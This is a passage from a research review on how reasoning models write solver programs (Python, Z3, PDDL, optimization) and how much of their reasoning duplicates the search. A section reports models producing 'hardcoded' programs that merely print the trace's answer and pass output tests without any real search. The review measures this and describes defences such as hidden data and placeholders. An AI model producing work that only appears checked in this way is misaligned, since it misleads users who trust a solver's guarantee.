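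Most of this work was redundant, because the program usually searched for the answer again. When a trace reached a complete answer and an independent program printed one, the two answers were identical in 88% of cases. The models also duplicated more work on larger problems. In meeting planning, they spent an average of 3,873 tokens solving the smallest third of problems and 10,971 solving the largest third.

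Models spent more of their reasoning trace solving the problem themselves when they had to program the search. In meeting planning, solving made up 38% of the trace for Python and about 18% for Z3. Z3 determines the order of the meetings automatically, but a model writing Python has to design a search over possible orders and may work through the actual problem to do so.

### Programs that print the trace's answer

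Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace instead of computing it. Some were hardcoded, meaning that they simply printed the trace's answer. For the seating problem, a hardcoded program would be

`print("Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3")`

The program contains no conditions and no search. It still passes a test of its output because the seating is correct. If the trace had wrongly put Cy in chair 1, the program would print that seating and fail the test.

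Other programs computed part of the answer but kept some of the trace's choices, such as which friend to meet first. A few did a full search, but their search order or tie-breaking rule favoured the answer in the trace. The table shows how often each kind of program was correct, which depends on whether the answer in the trace was right.

| Kind of program | Number | Correct when the trace was right | Correct when the trace was wrong |
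|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 19 |
| Some choices fixed | 88 | at least 93% | 1 of 13 |
| Search favours the trace's answer | 28 | at least 93% | 2 of 2 |
| Independent search | 1,628 | at least 93% | 32% of 84 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition of hardcoding. A hardcoded program's score measures the reasoning in the trace, which no solver has checked. An output test can't show that a program is hardcoded, since the other kinds also pass nearly every time when the trace is right. Users who rely on a hardcoded program because they think a solver guarantees its answer would be mistaken.

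Hardcoding was rare, and 40 of the 47 cases came from gpt-oss-120b writing Python for meeting planning. In one case, the model worked out in its trace when to leave, how long to travel and when to meet a friend, Robert. Its program only printed a list of sentences stating that plan.

An independent search is safer, but it can still repeat the trace's mistake. When the trace was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer. The model had probably misread a condition once and used that reading in both places. Checking the program against the trace wouldn't expose such a mistake.

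Running the program on new data exposes hardcoding. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) contains 164 constraint problems, 23 of which have additional hidden sets of data. On the strictest measure, a program has to solve the problem for every set. A hardcoded seating plan would fail if the hidden data barred Ann, instead of Cy, from chair 1. The researchers report significantly lower accuracy on this measure than with only the data in the prompt.

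### The value of working through an example

To test whether solving in the trace could still improve accuracy by helping the model understand the problem, Amonkar and colleagues compared replies to the same problem, adjusting for average differences between models, task sets and languages. Accuracy was only 0.7 points higher (95% interval −1.1 to +2.2) when solving made up ten percentage points more of the trace, and 0.5 points higher (−0.2 to +1.3) with each extra 1,000 tokens of solving. BlocksWorld was the exception, with accuracy 4.7 points higher for every ten points of solving, though the interval nearly reached zero.

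Programs from traces that contained no solving were 9 points less likely to be correct than the rest (interval 2 to 15), mainly because more of them crashed (25%, compared with 12%). Among programs that ran, the gap was 4 points and could be due to chance. The researchers therefore leave open the possibility that solving a problem first makes the program less likely to crash. For instance, a model that has worked through one schedule may be more likely to notice that its code has to convert clock times to minutes.

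The crash rates don't deserve too much weight. They can't describe all 2,000 replies, because they would imply about 280 crashes and only 209 programs failed to run. Leaving out the replies in the planning language brings the implied total close to 209, but it also leaves only about 150 traces without solving. Nearly all of these came from gpt-oss-120b, which writes much shorter traces than the other two models. A trace without solving may often just be a short one, in which the model also spent less time checking its code.

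### Hiding the numbers until run time

An experiment can separate these explanations better than a comparison of existing traces. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every value in the calendar and meeting problems with a placeholder. One calendar problem states that Person2 has meetings from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The numbering is shuffled, so T2 can be later than T3, and the model can't tell which hours are free. It can still write down the structure of the problem:

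`busy = {"Person2": [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]}`

When the program runs, it receives a list of the real values, such as 9:00 for T3, and searches for a time. The model never receives these values, so hardcoding is impossible.

The researchers also tried two warnings against solving problems in the trace, and a prompt with five problems. The table shows the change from the original prompt, with 95% intervals for accuracy. The methods ran on different sets of problems and models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

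| Change to the prompt | Tokens spent on solving | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against working out the answer first | −23% | +1 (−1 to +2) |
| Warning against doing calculations in the trace | −15% | 0 (−2 to +1) |
| Five problems in one prompt | −62% | −5.9 (−11.0 to −0.5) |
| Placeholders | −97% | +2.6 (−0.5 to +5.9) |

Placeholders cut the solving from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78 without reducing accuracy. Accuracy improved most when gpt-oss-120b wrote Python for meeting planning, rising from 66% to 82%. For 13 of the 28 meeting-planning problems that it got right only with placeholders, its earlier program had taken choices from the trace.

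This result makes it less likely that models need to solve a problem to write a good program for it. However, it covers two models and two task sets, and the method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. That isn't possible in a zebra puzzle, for example, because the clues are the structure.

Placeholders remove only one kind of thinking, so this isn't a comparison of thinking on and off. With placeholders, the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shrank by 31%, but Qwen3.8-27B wrote 54% more reasoning per problem. In the longest traces, the extra text dealt with values that the program might have to handle, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00. That reasoning may have been useful, and turning thinking off would remove it too.

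The five-problem prompt is closer to a test of less thinking because it cut all reasoning per problem by 61%, not just the solving. Accuracy fell by about 6 points overall and by 15 to 26 points on zebra puzzles. But the model also had to write five programs in one reply, which could itself cause mistakes. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-120b, on calendar and meeting problems in Python, putting several problems in one prompt slightly raised accuracy. Researchers could settle the question for Qwen3.8-27B by running the original prompts with its thinking switched off.

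### Programs that run and programs that are right

As with Lean, whether a program runs and whether it states the right problem are separate questions. Qwen3.8-27B solved 95% of the zebra puzzles with Python but 59% with Z3. Of its 100 Z3 programs, 38 gave no output, mostly because they used Z3 commands that don't exist. Of the 62 that gave an answer, 59 were right, which is also 95%. So the model mainly had trouble remembering Z3's commands, and thinking for many thousands of tokens didn't fix that.

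An error message can help a model fix its program, but it doesn't always lead to a correct one. Michailidis and colleagues had models check their own programs once, using the output or error message. For GPT-5.1, detectable errors such as crashes fell from 19 to 5 among the 164 problems, and programs that misrepresented the problem also became rarer. For Kimi K2, detectable errors fell from 37 to 16, but the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong result rose from 17 to 31. This increase of 14 offset two-thirds of the drop in detectable errors, and wrong results are harder for a user to notice.

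Similarly, more detailed instructions reduced crashes and raised accuracy overall, but some of the programs that now ran encoded the problem incorrectly.

Solver programs have one advantage over translations into logic or Lean when a user has several attempts and no answer key. Michailidis and colleagues could take a vote on the programs' printed solutions instead of their text. Voting works less well for problems like the seating example, where correct programs can print different answers, and it can't correct a misreading that most attempts share.

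### Planning languages

PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) is a formal language for describing problems whose solution is a sequence of actions. The model describes what each action requires and what it changes. For example, a robot's hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block, and afterwards the hand holds the block. The model also states the starting position and the goal, and a planner finds the steps.

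No published study seems to compare thinking on and off when models write PDDL, but *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for questions about planning problems. It tested 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on 1,040 questions of eight types. Thinking helped the models check whether a plan works and answer questions about single steps, such as which actions are possible in a given position and what position an action leads to.

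Thinking hardly helped with questions about everything that could happen later, such as which facts can never become true whatever the robot does, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan (called landmarks). Answering these questions may require searching a very large number of positions. Letting the models keep notes in files on the positions they had visited didn't solve the problem either.

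To write PDDL, a model mostly has to know what each action requires and changes, and the planner does the long search. Thinking might therefore help with the very part that the model has to write. This is an inference from a different task, and the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of thinking, because the prompt examples in the thinking condition also contained step-by-step reasoning, while the other examples gave only answers.

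### Optimization problems

An optimization program has to find the best permissible solution, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes. Reasoning models have done better than others at writing these programs, but the comparisons are between different models, not between one model with and without extended thinking. *OR-LLM-Agent* (Zhang and Luo, 2025) tested models on 83 optimization problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75.9% and o3-mini 77.1%, while no model without reasoning training solved more than about 63%. Some of this gap of at least 13 points may come from better training on code and mathematics.

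*ORThought* (2025) measured how much models gain from a prompt that guides them step by step through modelling logistics problems. DeepSeek-V3 gained 12.3 points and DeepSeek-R1 only about 3. The paper suggests that such guidance repeats what a reasoning model already does in its trace, and that R1 had less room to improve. The lack of room may be enough to explain R1's small gain, because GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, gained only 3.6 points.

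*PEARL* (2026) includes standard and reasoning-enabled versions of some models among its baselines. Only the pairs that are two settings of one model can isolate the effect of thinking, because the others are separately trained variants. The test checks only the value of the solution, such as the total cost, which must match the key to within about one part in a million. A program that leaves out a constraint can still pass if its optimal solution happens to satisfy that constraint. If thinking helped a model only by making it include such constraints, its score would not rise.
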